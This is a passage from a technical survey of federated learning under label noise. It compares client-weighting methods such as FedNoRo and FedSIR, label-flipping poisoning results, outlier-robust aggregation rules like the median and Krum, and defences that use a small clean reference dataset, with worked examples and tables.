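If every r_k is 1, this is FedAvg, and a client with r_k = 0 has no influence. The size of a client's dataset still strongly affects its weight. If a hospital holds 9,000 scans and a clinic holds 1,000, halving the hospital's score lowers its share of the average only from 90% to 82%.

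If the server had trusted labels, it could test each client's model on them and set r_k from the model's accuracy. Otherwise, it needs an indirect sign that a client's labels are bad.

### Signs of a noisy client

By default, the server's only evidence is the models that clients upload. It can measure how far each model is from the others, or compare them layer by layer. *Federated Noisy Client Learning* (2021) found that noisy clients distort the deeper layers of the shared model more than the early ones. Clients have to compute and send any other evidence, such as statistics on losses, prediction confidence or the geometry of the features.

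These signs measure label quality only indirectly. For example, one method that Dong and colleagues review gives more weight to clients whose training loss falls the most. Like training accuracy in FedRN, the drop in loss measures how easy a client's labels are to learn, not whether they are correct.

The server can get closer to measuring accuracy if it has some unlabelled images. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a method called FedDS in *Dawid-Skene-model-based label-noise mitigation for federated learning*. Every client's model predicts a class for each image, and the server treats the predictions as votes by annotators of unknown skill. It uses expectation-maximisation to estimate the images' true classes and how often each model predicts class j when the true class is c. A client's reliability is its rate of correct predictions, averaged over the classes, and FedDS uses this number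 as the client's weight, without n_k.

FedDS can fail in two ways. If most models confuse the same two classes, the estimated true classes will contain the same confusion. And a client that holds only three of ten classes may end up with a model that rarely classifies the other seven correctly. The client's reliability is then at most about 0.3, even if all its labels are correct.

### FedNoRo

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *FedNoRo*, had hospitals in mind, where some diagnoses are much rarer than others and only some clients have noisy labels. Their method works as follows:

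1. The clients train with FedAvg for 10 or 20 rounds. In the loss, each client adds the logarithm of its class shares to the model's raw scores. This "logit adjustment" compensates for the client's class prior.
2. As in FedELC, each client uploads a list of the shared model's average losses, one per class.
3. If a client has no samples of a class, the server fills the gap with the lowest loss that any client reported for that class. It then rescales the losses for each class to run from 0 to 1, so that hard classes don't dominate.
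4. The server fits a two-component mixture to the lists and treats the clients in the group with lower losses as clean.
5. Clean clients go on training with cross-entropy. Noisy clients learn partly from their recorded labels and partly from the shared model's predictions, whose share rises from 0 to 80% during training.
6. The server averages the models with weights that depend on distance.

For the last step, the server finds the distance d_k from each noisy client's model to the nearest clean client's model, and divides it by the largest such distance:

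d_k = min over clean clients j of ‖θ_k − θ_j‖, D_k = d_k / max_m d_m, r_k = e^(−D_k)

Clean clients have a distance of 0 and keep their full weight. The noisy client farthest from them keeps e^(−1), or 37%, of its weight, whether 5% or 70% of its labels are wrong, and no noisy client keeps less. If 12 of 20 equally large clients are noisy and all lie equally far from the clean ones, their share of the average falls only from 60% to 36%.

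Wu and colleagues tested FedNoRo on brain scans with five types of bleeding and on photographs of eight skin diseases, with each dataset divided among 20 clients. To produce realistic errors, they trained a separate network on each noisy client's correct labels and used it to generate wrong ones. The wrong labels fell mostly on images that were hard for the network to classify, and they were classes to which it assigned a high probability. The errors are therefore asymmetric, but unlike pair flips, they also depend on the image. The table gives recall in percent, averaged over the classes, for the last ten rounds.

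| Data, share of noisy clients, their noise rates | FedAvg | FedAvg with logit adjustment | FedCorr with logit adjustment | FedNoRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, none | 68.9 | 73.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Brain, 40%, 30–50% | 60.1 | 63.9 | 61.3 | 70.1 |
| Brain, 60%, 50–70% | 50.4 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 63.3 |
| Skin, none | 65.4 | 68.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Skin, 40%, 50–70% | 58.2 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 64.7 |
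| Skin, 60%, 50–70% | 49.9 | 56.1 | 54.3 | 60.7 |

Logit adjustment alone accounts for 3 to 6 points of the gain over FedAvg. The rest of FedNoRo adds another 4 to 8.

Reducing the noisy clients' weight was no better than excluding them. In the second row of the table, the distance-based weights alone raised recall from 63.9% to 68.2%, and excluding the noisy clients gave 68.1%. FedNoRo reached 70.1% only when noisy clients also learned from the shared model's predictions, which help only if the shared model is good. With ordinary FedAvg weights, learning from those predictions left recall on the brain scans at 64.0%. On the skin images with 60% noisy clients, it lowered recall from 56.1% to 43.6%.

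### FedSIR

*FedSIR* (2026) identifies noisy clients from the geometry of their features. Each client trains a pretrained network for five passes over its own data. For each label, it then finds the direction along which the feature vectors of the images with that label are largest overall, which is the leading singular vector of their feature matrix. The client measures the similarity of every pair of its classes as the absolute cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones.

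Wrong labels mix images of different classes, which makes the classes' directions more similar. Each client uploads the average similarity and average squared similarity over its pairs of classes, and the server fits a two-component mixture to these numbers.

The paper reports no results for asymmetric noise and leaves it to future work. A simple calculation suggests that the test would detect some of this noise. Suppose a client has ten equally common classes, the true features of each class lie along a single direction, and any two of these directions have a similarity of 0.5. Symmetric noise of 30% raises the average similarity to 0.63. If annotators instead swap labels within fixed pairs of classes 30% of the time, the average is also 0.63, with 0.82 for the swapped pairs and 0.61 for the others.

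But the similarity doesn't depend on which label goes with which group of images. A client that swaps cats and dogs 90% of the time gets the same score as one that swaps them 10% of the time, because its two groups are equally pure. Class-wise losses would identify the 90% client, since a shared model that has learned the classes properly would predict a different label for most of its images.

After the split, the noisy clients relabel their data every 20 rounds:

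1. Each clean client uploads the dominant direction of each of its classes and 12 further directions in which the features of that class vary.
2. The server merges these for each class and sends them to the noisy clients, together with a model averaged from clean clients only.
3. A noisy client computes its images' features with that model. For each image, it finds the class whose dominant direction fits best and the class whose further directions fit least.
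4. If both tests choose the same class, that class becomes the label. Otherwise the image keeps its old label.

Because the reference directions come from clean clients, one hospital's systematic labeling errors don't affect how they are corrected. This should help under asymmetric noise, provided that the server has correctly identified clean clients and that those clients together have examples of every class.

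Training then continues much as in FedNoRo, with weights based on distance. FedSIR uses r_k = e^(−d_k) and does not divide by the largest distance, so noisy clients have no guaranteed minimum weight. A client at a distance of 5 would keep less than 1% of its weight.

The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and a Dirichlet 0.5 split. Three clients have correct labels and the other seven have symmetric noise at the rate shown.

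| Method | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.6 | 40.2 |
| Only the clean clients | 78.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| FedNoRo | 82.7 | 81.7 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| FedSIR | 84.1 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.2 |

Excluding the noisy clients does more harm than including them as usual until about half of their labels are wrong. But in the very uneven Dirichlet 0.1 split, where five clients were clean, excluding the others was better at every noise rate. Whether to exclude noisy clients therefore depends on the clean clients' data as well as on how noisy the rest are.

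The weights contributed little to FedSIR's accuracy. In a Dirichlet 1.0 split, replacing them with ordinary FedAvg weights changed accuracy by less than 1 point at every noise rate, and slightly raised it at rates up to 50%. At 90% noise, removing the relabelling lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 80.0%.

### Energy scores and intrinsic dimensionality

FedLN, the framework in *Labeling Chaos to Learning Harmony*, includes a way to set the weights that takes less computation. In round 30, each client computes an energy score for each of its samples, s = log Σ_c e^(z_c), where z_c is the model's raw score for class c. The energy score is high when at least one class has a high raw score. For example, raw scores of 8, 2 and 1 give an energy of 8.0, while 3, 2.5 and 2 give 3.7. The client computes one set of energy scores with the shared model and another with its own newly trained model, and uploads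 both.

The server sets a threshold at the 75th percentile of the shared model's scores and estimates a client's noise rate from the share of the client model's scores that fall below it. The paper's formula counts the scores above the threshold, which contradicts its explanation that low scores indicate wrong labels. The server then multiplies the client's weight, n_k/n, by one minus the estimated noise rate. The weights as printed don't add up to 1, so the server has to divide each one by their sum. Otherwise, an average noise estimate of 40% would shrink every number in the model by 40% each round.

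The energy formula doesn't use the recorded label, so wrong labels can affect the score only through training, by making the model's predictions less confident. At a noise rate of 40% on CIFAR-10, a random correctly labelled sample had a higher score than a random mislabelled one 69% of the time when errors were evenly spread, and 65% of the time when they were more concentrated. At 70% noise the figures were 58% and 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. FedLN's experiments gave clients different amounts of data but roughly the same mix of classes, so they don't test how an uneven mix affects the estimate.

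FedLN can also estimate the noise rate with a separate pretrained network, by checking whether each image's label matches the majority label among its 100 nearest neighbours. By the same measure, this detects wrong labels 92 to 94% of the time, but only 62% when the noise rate is 70% and the errors are concentrated on a few classes. The majority label among a cat image's neighbours may then be "dog".

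DETECTION, from Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *An edge‐assisted federated contrastive learning method with local intrinsic dimensionality*, weights clients by the same dimensionality measure (LID) that FedCorr uses to find them. A common estimate, which Kang and colleagues also use, takes the distances r_1 to r_k from a sample to its k nearest neighbours:

LID = −1 / (average of log(r_i / r_k))

Three neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give an LID of 3.3, while three at 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give an LID of 19. DETECTION gives less weight to clients with high LID values. Like energy, LID does not use the labels once the model is trained.

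### When rare data looks like noise

A client with correct labels for unusual cases can have a higher average loss than a client that mislabels some ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues give the example of a cancer hospital in a federation where most scans are healthy. Suppose the shared model's average loss is 0.3 on correctly labelled healthy scans, 1.5 on correctly labelled malignant scans, and 3 on healthy scans labelled "malignant". A cancer hospital with 80% malignant scans and perfect labels has an average loss of 1.26. A general hospital that has only healthy scans but labels 20% of them "malignant" has an average loss of 0.84. A server that ranks clients by average loss would penalise the cancer hospital.

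A client's loss also depends on the direction of its errors. The same paper points out that a hospital that mislabels benign tumours as healthy will have a lower loss than one that mislabels them as malignant, because the model gives most scans a high probability of being healthy. Errors towards a common class are therefore the hardest to detect, and they also make the model stop recognising rare classes.

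Cutting a noisy client's weight can also reduce the influence of a rare class. Suppose the client holds 80% of that class's examples and the server cuts its weight to a fifth. The class then keeps 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 36% of its former weight. If the client also holds 10% of the examples from each common class, those classes keep 92% of theirs, so renormalising brings the rare class back only to about 39%.

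The remaining labels are cleaner, but that may not make up for the loss. For example, the client might label 40% of its rare images as a common class while all other labels are correct. Treating the weights as if they applied to samples gives a rough guide to the effect. Before the cut, 68% of the rare images across all clients have the right label and 32% have the wrong one. An ideal model trained on these labels predicts the rare class only when its true odds are at least 1/(0.68 − 0.32), or 2.8 to 1. After the cut, the correctly labelled share is 29.6% of the original total and the mislabelled share is 6.4%. The required odds rise to 0.92/(0.296 − 0.064), or 4 to 1, so the model is less likely to predict the rare class. In this example, the cut would help only if the client mislabelled nearly half or more of its rare images. At 60%, it would lower the required odds from 25 to 1 to about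 5.5 to 1.

FedNoRo compares clients class by class, so the server judges the cancer hospital's malignant scans against other hospitals' malignant scans. Wu and colleagues tested this on the brain scans with 6 noisy clients out of 20. The percentages they report for LID imply that it flagged all 6 noisy clients but also 5 clean ones. Average prediction confidence flagged 12 clients, only one of them noisy. With the average loss, 57% of the flagged clients were noisy. With class-wise losses, logit adjustment and rescaling, the server found 99.7% of the noisy clients, and 98.8% of those it flagged were noisy. With 8 noisy clients, it found 90% of them and flagged no clean ones.

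This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that LID separates correct from wrong labels even on uneven data, because they compared samples within a client. The server compares averages between clients, which also depend on which classes each client holds. FedSIR's similarity has the same problem. A client with only cats and dogs may have a higher average similarity than one with cats and trucks, simply because cats and dogs look alike.

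Class-wise losses also have weaknesses. If only one client holds a class, the server fills in that client's loss for every other client, so the comparison contains no information about the class that most needs protection. The filled-in values also become zeros after rescaling, which makes a noisy client with few classes look cleaner than it is. If a client has only two images of a class, their average loss is weak evidence about its annotators. FedNoRo also still gives each client a single weight, so a hospital that mislabels one diagnosis loses influence on every diagnosis.

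The mixture model also needs some clients to be clean. *One Round Is All You Need* (2026) studies hospitals that each annotate only some diseases and record the others as absent. Every client has one-sided errors, so there is no clean group to find. The paper's comparison therefore omits FedNoRo's detection stage and uses only the second stage. Dong and colleagues' review notes that FedNoRo's grouping can also become unstable when noise is severe.

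### What the statistics reveal, and secure aggregation

Wu and colleagues call their detection step privacy-preserving because clients upload only their average loss for each diagnosis. The server can still tell from those averages which diagnoses a hospital has never recorded, and a high value suggests a diagnosis the hospital gets wrong. If a hospital has only one patient with a disease, the average is that patient's own loss. Xu and colleagues argue that FedCorr's single LID score reflects only how well the local model separates the classes, which is much less specific information.

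FedLN uploads two numbers per sample, so the server learns how many samples a client has and how confidently the models classify them. FedSIR uses only two numbers per client to find the noisy clients, but the clean clients later upload 13 directions for each class. If a client has only one image in a class, these directions reveal that image's feature vector except for its length and sign, whereas RFL's centroids reveal the full vector.

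Many federated systems are designed to keep the server from seeing any individual client's model. In secure aggregation, pairs of clients agree on random numbers, which one client adds to its upload and the other subtracts. If two clients want to send 0.30 and 0.50 and agree on 5.12, they send 5.42 and −4.62. The server can't recover either value, but the sum is still 0.80. FedAvg works with secure aggregation because it needs only the weighted sum of the models. FedNoRo and FedDS are incompatible with it because FedNoRo needs the distance between individual models and FedDS has to run each client's model separately.

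Some weighting is still possible under secure aggregation. If a client can compute its own r_k, for example with FedLN's nearest-neighbour check, it can upload n_k·r_k·θ_k and n_k·r_k under the same masks. The server sums each quantity across clients and divides the first total by the second, without learning any client's score. FedSO, by Peng and colleagues, applies the weights earlier, inside the training loss. It divides each sample's trust by the average trust across the federation, so a client whose labels have half the average trust has its loss halved, while the server still averages by n_k. FedSO needs only the total of the clients' trust values, which secure aggregation could supply. Both approaches rely on clients to report or apply their own scores honestly.

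Cryptography can also let the server do more than add up hidden updates. *PPFPL* (2025) uses two servers and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, to combine clients' updates while limiting the influence of outliers. This protects the updates from inspection, but a client with rare, correctly labelled data can still be an outlier and lose influence.

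## Deliberate label flipping and outlier-resistant averaging

In a targeted label-flipping attack, malicious clients relabel all their images of one source class as one target class, say dogs as cats, and then train as usual. According to *GShield* (2025), the attacker wants the shared model to make this mistake without performing much worse overall. At a malicious client, the dog row of the transition matrix has a 1 under "cat", and all other labels are correct. This is the most one-sided form of asymmetric noise, and the pooled matrix looks the same whether the clients are careless or hostile.

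The attacker, however, can pick any pair of classes, even ones that look nothing alike, take over clients that hold much of the source class, and decide when those clients take part.

### What an attack does to the source class

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, tested label flipping on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, which all had the same mix of classes. Five clients took part in each round. When 10% of the clients labelled dogs as cats, the model's recall for dogs fell by 8 points; with 20% it fell by 25, and with 30% by 50. With 40%, the model no longer recognised any dogs, yet its overall accuracy dropped only from 78.3% to 74.4%. With 10% malicious clients, recall for the eight uninvolved classes changed by less than 0.2 points in total. A server that monitors only average accuracy could easily miss such an attack.

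The result at 40% is worse than expected from the pooled labels, since 60% of the dogs were still labeled correctly. One reason may be the shifted threshold, which makes the model misclassify less clear dogs. Another may be client sampling. If 20 of 50 clients are malicious and the server picks five at random, attackers are the majority in about 31% of rounds.

The model recovered when the malicious clients took part only before round 75 of 200. When they joined from round 75 on, recall for dogs ended at 57.5% if the final round included a malicious client and at 73.1% if it didn't. The most damaging pair of classes was hard to predict. Relabelling airplanes as birds, which the clean model rarely confused, often did more harm than relabelling dogs as cats.

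In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested a broader attack on CIFAR-10, in which 8 of 20 clients swapped the labels of all ten classes in fixed pairs. With a Dirichlet 1.0 split, plain averaging reached 44.2% accuracy. Accuracy was 71.9% when the same eight clients flipped half of their labels, and 73.6% when they flipped a quarter. When only two clients attacked but flipped all their labels, it was 74.3%. The last two attacks both corrupt about 10% of the pooled labels, so in this test it made little difference whether the wrong labels were spread over eight clients or concentrated in two.

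### Four rules that resist outliers

The server can replace the average with a rule that ignores unusual updates. Researchers designed these rules for "Byzantine" clients, which may send the server anything, because of a bug or out of malice. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the four best-known rules.

Suppose four honest clients propose changing a parameter by 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and a malicious client proposes changing it by −5. The mean change is −0.18, so the malicious client alone has reversed the direction of the update.

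- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, which is 1.0.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Without −5 and 1.3, the average is 0.93.
- Krum picks one client's entire update. If up to f of n clients may be malicious, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and chooses the update with the lowest total. With n = 5 and f = 1, it counts two neighbours. The update 1.1 scores 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 and wins, while −5 scores 68.5. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring updates.
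- RFA (robust federated aggregation) uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For a single parameter and equally large clients, this is the ordinary median, 1.0. Its total distance is 6.7, compared with 9.6 for the mean.

These rules assume that honest updates lie close together and malicious ones lie far away. Zhang and colleagues list all four as designed for balanced IID data. With uneven data, the outlier may be the client whose update is most useful to the model. Suppose nobody is attacking, and the parameter controls how readily the model predicts "cat". One client has all the cat examples and proposes 5. The other four have none, so they push "cat" down and propose −1.0, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.6.

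| Rule | One attacker | One client with all the cats |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.18 | 0.34 |
| Median | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.93 | −0.77 |
| Krum | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | −0.8 |

All four rules give a sensible answer in the first case. In the second, they all teach the model to stop predicting "cat".

The geometric median works better than the coordinate-wise median when there are many parameters, because it treats each update as a whole. If three clients each change a different parameter, with updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model does not change. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean. RFA computes the geometric median by repeatedly averaging the updates, weighting each in inverse proportion to its distance from the current centre. If all the updates are about equally far from the centre,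 they get about equal weights, and RFA is close to FedAvg.

### Results with honest but noisy clients

FNBench applied these rules to clients with ordinary label noise. Jiang and colleagues configured Krum and the trimmed mean for 30% bad clients, although the noise rates rose gradually from 0 to 40%. The table gives F1 scores under pair flip.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, sharding | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 1.0 | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5 | CIFAR-100, sharding |
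|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 54.3 | 76.8 | 63.8 | 34.5 |
| RFA | 54.3 | 74.1 | 65.6 | 34.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 42.0 | 64.6 | 54.9 | 20.8 |
| Median | 38.2 | 72.3 | 64.2 | 8.4 |
| Krum | 13.8 | 38.2 | 15.3 | 1.5 |

RFA stays close to FedAvg throughout, as expected if clients with uneven data are all about equally far from the centre. It seems harmless but gives little protection. The median roughly matches FedAvg under the Dirichlet splits and collapses under sharding, where most clients lack any given class. Krum is the worst rule in every setting. In each round it replaces the shared model with one client's model, and under sharding on CIFAR-10 that client has seen about five classes at most.

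Under the Dirichlet splits, the trimmed mean scores 8 to 9 points below the median, which is odd. The median is the most extreme form of trimming, so the trimmed mean should score somewhere between the median and FedAvg. An implementation detail may be responsible.

The median beat FedAvg by 2 to 5 points in all three CIFAR-10 splits under heavy symmetric noise, with noise rates of up to 80%. FNBench has no pair-flip runs at those rates.

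### When the plain mean is more robust

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, offer a theoretical reason to keep the mean. Their malicious clients can change any of their labels but otherwise follow the training procedure. The analysis uses three quantities:

- δ is the share of clients that are poisoned.
- ξ is the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, so it measures how uneven the data is.
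- A is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average.

They measure error by the squared length of the gradient on the honest clients' data, which is zero when no small change to the model would improve it. After long training, the error that remains is at most of the order of

δ²·A² for the mean and ρ²·ξ² for a robust rule.

The factor ρ depends on the rule, but it is at least the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. With 10% poisoned clients, that minimum is 0.125, close to δ. With 40%, it is 1, which is 2.5 times δ.

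The comparison therefore depends on A and ξ. Changing a label can't make a gradient arbitrarily large. In softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer, an image's gradient for a class's weights is its pixel values times the difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 or 0). That difference is never larger than 1 in size, so A is bounded. If every honest client has only one class, the honest clients' gradients also point in very different directions, and ξ is about as large as A. The poisoned updates are then no more extreme than the honest ones, so a rule that removes outliers removes mostly honest information.

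Peng, Li and colleagues also prove that no method that treats all clients alike can guarantee an error below the order of δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². The mean achieves this order of error whenever A is at most about as large as ξ. This doesn't prove that the robust rules are worse, because ρ²·ξ² is only an upper limit on their error. The theorem covers training in which clients send an update after every step, not FedAvg, in which they make several local passes before sending one.

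One of the ten clients in the experiments was poisoned, with digit b changed to 9 − b for some share of its labels. The table shows accuracy in percent for a small network on MNIST. It includes results for LFighter, a defence that clusters the clients' updates and discards the smaller, denser cluster.

| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped at the poisoned client | Mean | Trimmed mean | LFighter |
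|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 94.2 | 92.7 | 94.3 |
| 0.1 | None | 94.1 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 80.5 | 94.5 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 80.1 | 86.8 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 72.6 | 81.6 |

The mean beat the trimmed mean in all 36 tested combinations of split and flip rate. It won because it keeps information from honest clients that trimming discards, not because it copes better with flipped labels. In the most uneven split, the trimmed mean scored 14 points lower than the mean when nobody was attacking. The attack then lowered the trimmed mean's score by another 7 or 8 points and the mean's by 9 or 10. LFighter, a more selective defence, still beat the mean by 11 points at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 when all labels were flipped. The experiments did not include the median, Krum or RFA.

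High average accuracy also doesn't mean that the model has learned the attacked class. In another of their tests, each client held one class, so no client had correct labels for the poisoned client's class and the model couldn't learn it under any averaging rule. The mean did best in that test because it preserved more of the other nine classes.

### The case for the robust rules

The theorem's guarantee for the mean no longer holds once a client can alter the update itself. If the malicious client in the first example sends −500 instead of −5, the mean drops to −99, while the median is still 1.0. Zhang and colleagues tested eight attacks of this kind. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the attacks and over even and uneven data, was 57.2% with the mean, 60.2% with Krum, 61.8% with the trimmed mean, 66.8% with RFA and 68.8% with the median. On MNIST, the median reached 72.5% against 62.4%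 for the mean, and the other three rules did slightly worse than the mean.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, argue that this wider protection need not have a drawback. They prove that even if malicious clients send arbitrary updates, a version of the trimmed mean leaves an error proportional to the share of malicious clients times how much the honest clients' gradients differ. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error of a lower order even when malicious clients only poison their data.

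The two theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Farhadkhani and colleagues let an attacker change the data in any way, so a poisoned gradient can lie arbitrarily far from the honest ones, whereas Peng, Li and colleagues allow only changes that keep it within the distance A of them. Both results ignore constant factors, which could easily account for the 14-point drop that trimming caused on MNIST.

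Robust rules can help against pure label flipping too, if the attack is strong and the data is split fairly evenly across clients. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues where 8 of 20 clients flipped all their labels, the median raised accuracy from 42.1% to 62.9% on evenly split data, and Multi-Krum raised it to 72.9%. Under the Dirichlet 1.0 split, the median reached 57.9% and Multi-Krum 60.8%, but Multi-Krum's accuracy varied by about 16 points between runs.

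In other experiments, the gains depend heavily on the aggregation rule. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), label flipping cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.3% to 31.8% when the server used the mean. Under the same attack, the median and the trimmed mean both reached 33.2%, and Krum reached 60.2%. Without the attack, Krum reached only 60.3%, 7 points below the mean. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) tested intrusion detection with half of the clients holding no examples of intrusions. Under a combined label-flipping attack, the trimmed mean's F1 score was 0.64, and the attack succeeded more than half the time.

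The right averaging rule therefore depends on what a bad client can do. Peng, Li and colleagues give the example of a large organisation's secure email system, where hostile users can mark spam as legitimate but can't alter the training software. The mean is a reasonable choice there, and also among hospitals that run trusted software on doubtful labels. It is a poor choice if strangers can join with their own software.

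As a compromise, the server can clip long updates by scaling any update longer than a limit M down to length M before averaging. No client's update can be more than 2M from the average of the honest clipped updates, which restores the kind of bound that the mean needs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests against altered updates, clipping reached 65.4% on CIFAR-10 and 77.9% on MNIST, well above the plain mean on both. Clipping does little against flipped labels, because they can produce updates of ordinary length.

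### Comparing clients with the same classes

Rahman and colleagues propose AntiFLipper, a defence that tries to distinguish clients with an unusual mix of classes from clients with wrong labels. Each client reports how many samples it has of each class and for how many of them the shared model's prediction matches the label. The server uses these reports to estimate the model's accuracy on each class, and then calculates the accuracy each client should report. If the model classifies 90% of dogs and 50% of cats correctly, a client with 80% cats and 20% dogs should report 58%. A report of 57% from that client is therefore unremarkable, even though a client with equal numbers of both should report 70%. A second test compares the direction of each client's final-layer update with that of the median update. Clients that repeatedly fail lose their influence on the shared model.

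Under the Dirichlet 1.0 split, AntiFLipper found all eight attackers in every run, excluded no honest clients and reached 72.0% accuracy. The adjustment for classes is essential when the data is very uneven. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and no attackers, a version that used unadjusted accuracies excluded an average of 18 of the 20 honest clients.

But attackers can lie in their reports. When they reported results for their original, correct labels, AntiFLipper still caught all of them under the milder split, but under the very uneven one it caught only 1 of 24 across three runs. There, the attackers held most of the samples of some classes, so their own reports determined the standard for those classes. When attackers flipped only half of their labels, AntiFLipper identified them all but still scored slightly lower than plain averaging (71.3% against 71.9%) because it also lost their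 correct labels.

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a 2026 review, recommends that servers filter more cautiously when data is uneven. It says strongly uneven data may require a trusted signal, such as validation on a small reference dataset.

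## Correction with a small clean dataset on the server

Most of the defences so far judge labels by comparing them with other labels from the clients, so they tend to fail once a wrong label is the most common one for a class. A clean reference set, a small dataset with trusted labels, gives the server a standard that doesn't depend on the clients' labels. Some methods use unlabelled public images instead, but they protect less against systematic errors.

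### Weighting clients

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *FOCUS*, use clean data to decide how much each client's model should count. A round works as follows:

1. The server computes LS_k, the loss of client k's model on the clean data.
2. Client k computes LL_k, the loss of the shared model on its own data, and uploads this number.
3. The server adds the two losses, E_k = LS_k + LL_k, and computes the client's credibility, where α is a constant that the server chooses:

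C_k = 1 − e^(αE_k) / Σ_i e^(αE_i)

4. In the next average, client k has the weight n_k·C_k / Σ_i n_i·C_i.

Wrong labels should raise both losses, because the client's model has learned mistakes and a good shared model's predictions differ from the client's labels. Suppose four equally large clients have E values of 1, 1, 1 and 3, and α is 1. The first three clients each have a credibility of 0.90 and the last has 0.29, so the last client's share of the average falls from 25% to 10%.

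The formula works poorly when many clients are noisy, because the fractions it subtracts always add up to 1 across all clients. If ten of 20 equally large clients are equally noisy, each keeps a credibility of at least 0.9, and their combined share falls from 50% to 47% at best. The printed formulas also add up the losses instead of averaging them. A hospital with 9,000 scans would therefore have nine times the LL_k of a clinic with 1,000 scans and the same average loss, and would lose more credibility just because it has more scans.

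In one experiment, four clients held motion-sensor recordings of everyday activities, and one of them had random labels. FOCUS improved accuracy by 5.82% over FedAvg, with a clean set as large as a fifth of all the data. In another, three hospitals had recorded hand tremor in Parkinson's disease, and two experts agreed on labels for the clean set. FOCUS improved accuracy by 7.24% and gave a lower weight to the hospital that Chen and colleagues expected to make the most mistakes. However, nobody had measured the hospitals' real error rates, and the same two experts also labelled the test data.

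### Filtering samples

A model trained on clean data can also judge individual labels. Tuor, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Noisy and Irrelevant Data in Federated Learning*, call this a benchmark model and use it before federated training begins:

1. The owner of the clean data trains the benchmark model on one part of it and computes the model's losses on the rest.
2. Each client computes the benchmark model's loss on every one of its own samples and uploads the list.
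3. The server looks for a loss threshold λ such that the clients' losses below λ are distributed as much like the clean losses as possible.
4. Each client drops the samples with losses above λ, and normal training starts.

The server compares two distributions by their Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between their cumulative curves. Suppose half of the clean losses are below 1 and all are below 3, while 30% of the clients' losses are below 1 and 60% are below 3. If the clients keep only samples with losses below 3, half of the kept losses are below 1, as in the clean data. The clients therefore use 3 as the threshold and drop the other 40% of their samples.

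In one test with asymmetric noise, Tuor and colleagues used handwritten characters from 62 classes. At three quarters of the clients, they changed every label in the first 32 classes to the class two places down the list. About 37.5% of all labels were wrong, but in the affected classes about 75% were wrong, far past the reversal point. With a clean set 1 to 5% of the size of the original data, training with the filter was still almost as accurate as training on correct data alone. However, characters two places apart mostly look different, so a weak benchmark model could detect these errors more easily than confusions between similar classes.

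The filter still relies on the small-loss rule, although the losses now come from a model that has never seen the clients' labels. Dong and colleagues point out that it tends to discard correctly labelled samples that are hard to classify. The filter also reveals one loss per sample to the server, while FOCUS reveals only one number per client.

### Removing clients

*Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* (Morafah, Chang and colleagues, 2024) presents ClipFL, a three-phase method that uses clean data to remove clients altogether. The experiments split the CIFAR images among 100 clients, ten of which take part in each round.

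1. For 80 rounds, the server measures the accuracy of each uploaded model on 5,000 clean images. It averages only the best five models, and each of the other five clients gets one point on its "noise candidacy score".
2. The server permanently removes the half of the clients with the most points.
3. The remaining clients train for another 40 rounds with FedAvg.

Counting points over many rounds makes the decision less dependent on one bad result. But an average client takes part in only eight of the first 80 rounds, and the score is a simple total, so a clean client that the server happens to select often can collect more points than a noisy one it selects rarely. Dividing each client's points by the number of rounds it took part in would correct this.

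Half of the clients had symmetric noise at the rate shown in the table. Training started from a pretrained network, and all figures are percentages for CIFAR-10.

| Split, noise rate | FedAvg accuracy | ClipFL accuracy | Noisy clients among those removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 50% | 55.6 | 69.4 | 98 |
| Even, 80% | 42.2 | 59.1 | 94 |
| Dirichlet 0.5, 50% | 43.4 | 49.6 | 72 |
| Dirichlet 0.5, 80% | 34.6 | 48.3 | 80 |

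In the third row, the server removed 36 noisy clients and 14 clean ones, and 14 noisy clients stayed. It removed exactly as many clients as were noisy, an advantage that a real server would lack. On evenly split data, FedAvg did better than ClipFL when less than about 30% of the noisy clients' labels were wrong. The FedSIR experiments showed the same pattern. Morafah and colleagues did not test asymmetric noise.

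### Learning a weight for every sample

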